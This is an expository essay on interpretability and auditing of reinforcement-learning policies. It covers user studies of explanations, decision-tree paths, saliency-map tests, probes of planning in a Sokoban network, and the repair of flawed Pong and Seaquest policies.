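In the Minecraft study, people rated the robot as more intelligent when it displayed its tree, although explanations slowed the skilled players. Researchers who measure interpretability only by asking people's opinion of a policy would miss that slowdown. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues had 19 machine-learning practitioners rate four kinds of readable Pong policy, and their own tree programs received the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. The practitioners are well placed to judge code, but their ratings don't show whether they could have predicted what the policies would do or repaired them.

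*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of explanations with their success in using them. The researchers trained neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the networks' decisions and asked which goal each network was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

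| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map of the parts of the screen that mattered | 22.5% |

People did better than chance with the reward forecasts mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus sign. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found an explanation or how well they felt they understood it. With the descriptions of the next action, the more confident people were, the less often they were right.

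### What a path and a single step leave out

A decision tree provides what looks like a complete reason for each decision, namely the answers along the path. Some of those answers may have nothing to do with it. Suppose a tree recommends switching at a substation if lines 1 and 2 are both overloaded, or if lines 3 and 4 are. One path through it is:

1. Is line 1 overloaded? Yes.
2. Is line 2 overloaded? No.
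3. Is line 3 overloaded? Yes.
4. Is line 4 overloaded? Yes, so switch.

The overloads on lines 3 and 4 are enough to justify the recommendation, whatever the state of the other two lines. An operator who reads the whole path might wrongly conclude that line 2 had to be working normally. If the rule covered ten pairs of lines instead of two, the longest path would have twenty answers, but only two of them would be needed to justify the recommendation.

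Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) that a path in a decision tree can be longer than the reason for its decision by any amount. They also trained trees on a wide range of public datasets with standard tools and found that most of the trees had paths with unnecessary conditions.

Software can remove the excess answers quickly. It drops them one at a time and checks whether any leaf with a different action has become reachable. If so, it puts the answer back. Here it would drop the answers about lines 1 and 2 and keep the other two. The same check is much harder on a neural network, where it requires a solver like Reluplex. The fault is in how people read trees, but a printed path, such as one of up to 18 answers from the tree for grid switching, is still a poor explanation until someone shortens it.

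A program can also obscure a simple rule with odd conditions. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same action as the expert every time, but each of its five tests subtracts a quantity, such as the number of days since planting or the weight of the grain, from the amount of nitrogen. An agronomist confirmed that these quantities made sense, but the expert's rule is far easier to understand.

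A rule may be easy to follow at each step and still give no idea of how a long run will go. For example, one rule halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps starting from 26 but 111 starting from 27, with the number climbing to 9,232 on the way.

A controller in a closed loop applies its rule repeatedly, and physics changes the system's state between applications. Understanding a single step may therefore not reveal what the controller does over many steps. People who saw descriptions of Ms. Pac-Man's next action had this problem, since "move left" fits almost any goal. For the same reason, two experts had to run experiments to work out what the bin-packing rule c14 does, although they understood every operation in it.

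### The Pong player that followed its opponent

The best evidence for readable policies comes from the game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents whose decisions pass through concepts that people can name, such as the ball's position or the distance between two objects. When the researchers examined the rules for Pong, they found that the agent used the height of the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, when it should have used the height of the ball.

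This works in the ordinary game because the computer opponent tracks the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated. Nobody could have detected the fault by watching the agent play or from its score.

To confirm the problem, the researchers changed the game so that the opponent stays still after returning the ball. If the opponent stops at height 40 and the ball then drifts to height 100, an agent that follows the opponent waits at 40 and misses. Many policies did badly in this version. The researchers then corrected their agent by hiding the opponent from it and retraining it.

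Kohler and colleagues later found the same dependence in one of their own Pong programs, where one of six tests used the opponent's vertical position. They replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test without retraining. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still.

A black-box policy would also have failed the test with the motionless opponent, so in principle researchers could have found the fault by testing alone. But they would have had to think of that test among countless others. They knew to run it because they had read the policy's rules. Learning what to test is probably the most useful thing an auditor can get from a readable policy, and here it took only a short program and someone who knew how Pong works.

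The same group also edited a policy for Seaquest, a submarine game. According to the manual, the aim is to rescue divers, but the score rewards shooting enemies, so the policy collected divers and never took them to the surface. Adding one line at the top of the program that made the submarine surface once it had a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. The program's structure helped more with fixing the problem than with finding it, since anyone who had read the manual could have spotted it by watching the policy play.

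Both repairs depended on the policies receiving named objects instead of the screen image. If a separate network had to find those objects, a fault in that network would not appear in the rules.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes making repair the standard test of an explanation. The researchers plan to break controllers on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre read 5 °C too high. An AI coding agent will then use one explanation method to investigate and repair the controller, and the method's score will be how well the repaired controller performs. Another agent will attempt the same repair without any explanation method. The researchers chose AI agents partly because tests with people cost far more, and they acknowledge that what helps an AI agent may not help a person.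 The paper presents only a design and has no results yet.

### Testing saliency maps

Many researchers would prefer to keep the unrestricted network and find out how it works. They often use saliency maps, which did so badly in the Ms. Pac-Man study. These maps highlight parts of an image, and people usually supply their own explanation of why those parts mattered.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations based on saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). One was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball breaks the bricks from behind. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the network has learned to aim for tunnels. Using a version of the game that let them rearrange the bricks, they moved the tunnel. The highlighting didn't reliably follow the tunnel,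 so it seemed to depend on the location at least as much as on the tunnel.

In another game, Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. When the researchers altered the displayed score in various ways, the network played worse by different amounts, but the maps looked much the same. The maps therefore couldn't show how much the display mattered. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to come up with ideas, then testing those ideas by changing the game.

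Untested saliency maps can also mislead people, as the Ms. Pac-Man answers suggest. For each of the four goals, the most common answer among people who saw a map was wrong. Towers and colleagues point out that these maps work only if the network relies on the same parts of the screen that people consider important for a given goal.

Making a saliency map takes very little effort, but testing an explanation drawn from it takes much more. Someone has to turn the explanation into a precise claim, build a simulator they can alter, and compare many runs. In an audit, those runs would be the evidence, and the map would only have helped choose them.

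Other post-hoc methods have done better. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a network that played Space Invaders without information about its own ship's position. The researchers showed non-experts altered game images in which the network would have chosen a different action. The share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. The method helped explain a black box, but the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what people should find.

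### Finding a plan inside a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good players have to think ahead. The network had learned by trial and error, and the researchers wanted to know whether it planned even though nobody had programmed it to.

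The researchers began by guessing what a plan would have to contain. For each square of the board, a plan might record the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. They then trained *probes*, very simple classifiers that each predict one such fact from the network's internal activity. If a simple classifier succeeds, the network must be storing the fact in a fairly direct form. The probes worked, and together they mapped the route the network was going to take. As the network computed, the route grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when it ran into an obstacle.

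A probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses, so the researchers also altered the plan. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's internal activity to represent the long route, and the network usually took it. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because changing the supposed reason changed the behaviour in the predicted way. It also covers behaviour over many steps, which a list of single decisions does not.

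The work required a research team to choose the right concepts, label positions from many games, train the probes and design levels for the final test. The network's design helped somewhat. Its internal layers keep the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Nobody had restricted the network to make it readable, but a network without that layout would probably have been harder to study.

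Used as an audit, this could support a narrow claim, such as that the network usually represents its route before it moves and acts on that representation. An auditor might even use the probes to detect a bad route before the network takes it. But the method finds only the concepts someone thought to look for, and it can't show that nothing else influences the moves. In Pong, by contrast, the researchers could read all the rules and find a dependence they hadn't suspected. Auditors would also have to recheck the probes after any retraining, since the network might store its plan differently.

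It is unclear how often such methods would help an investigator who doesn't already know what to look for. Rachum and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this question, both on language models. One found that tools that score well on their own often fail to help an AI agent investigate. The other found that most methods that examine a model's internals did no better than questioning the model from outside on the same budget.
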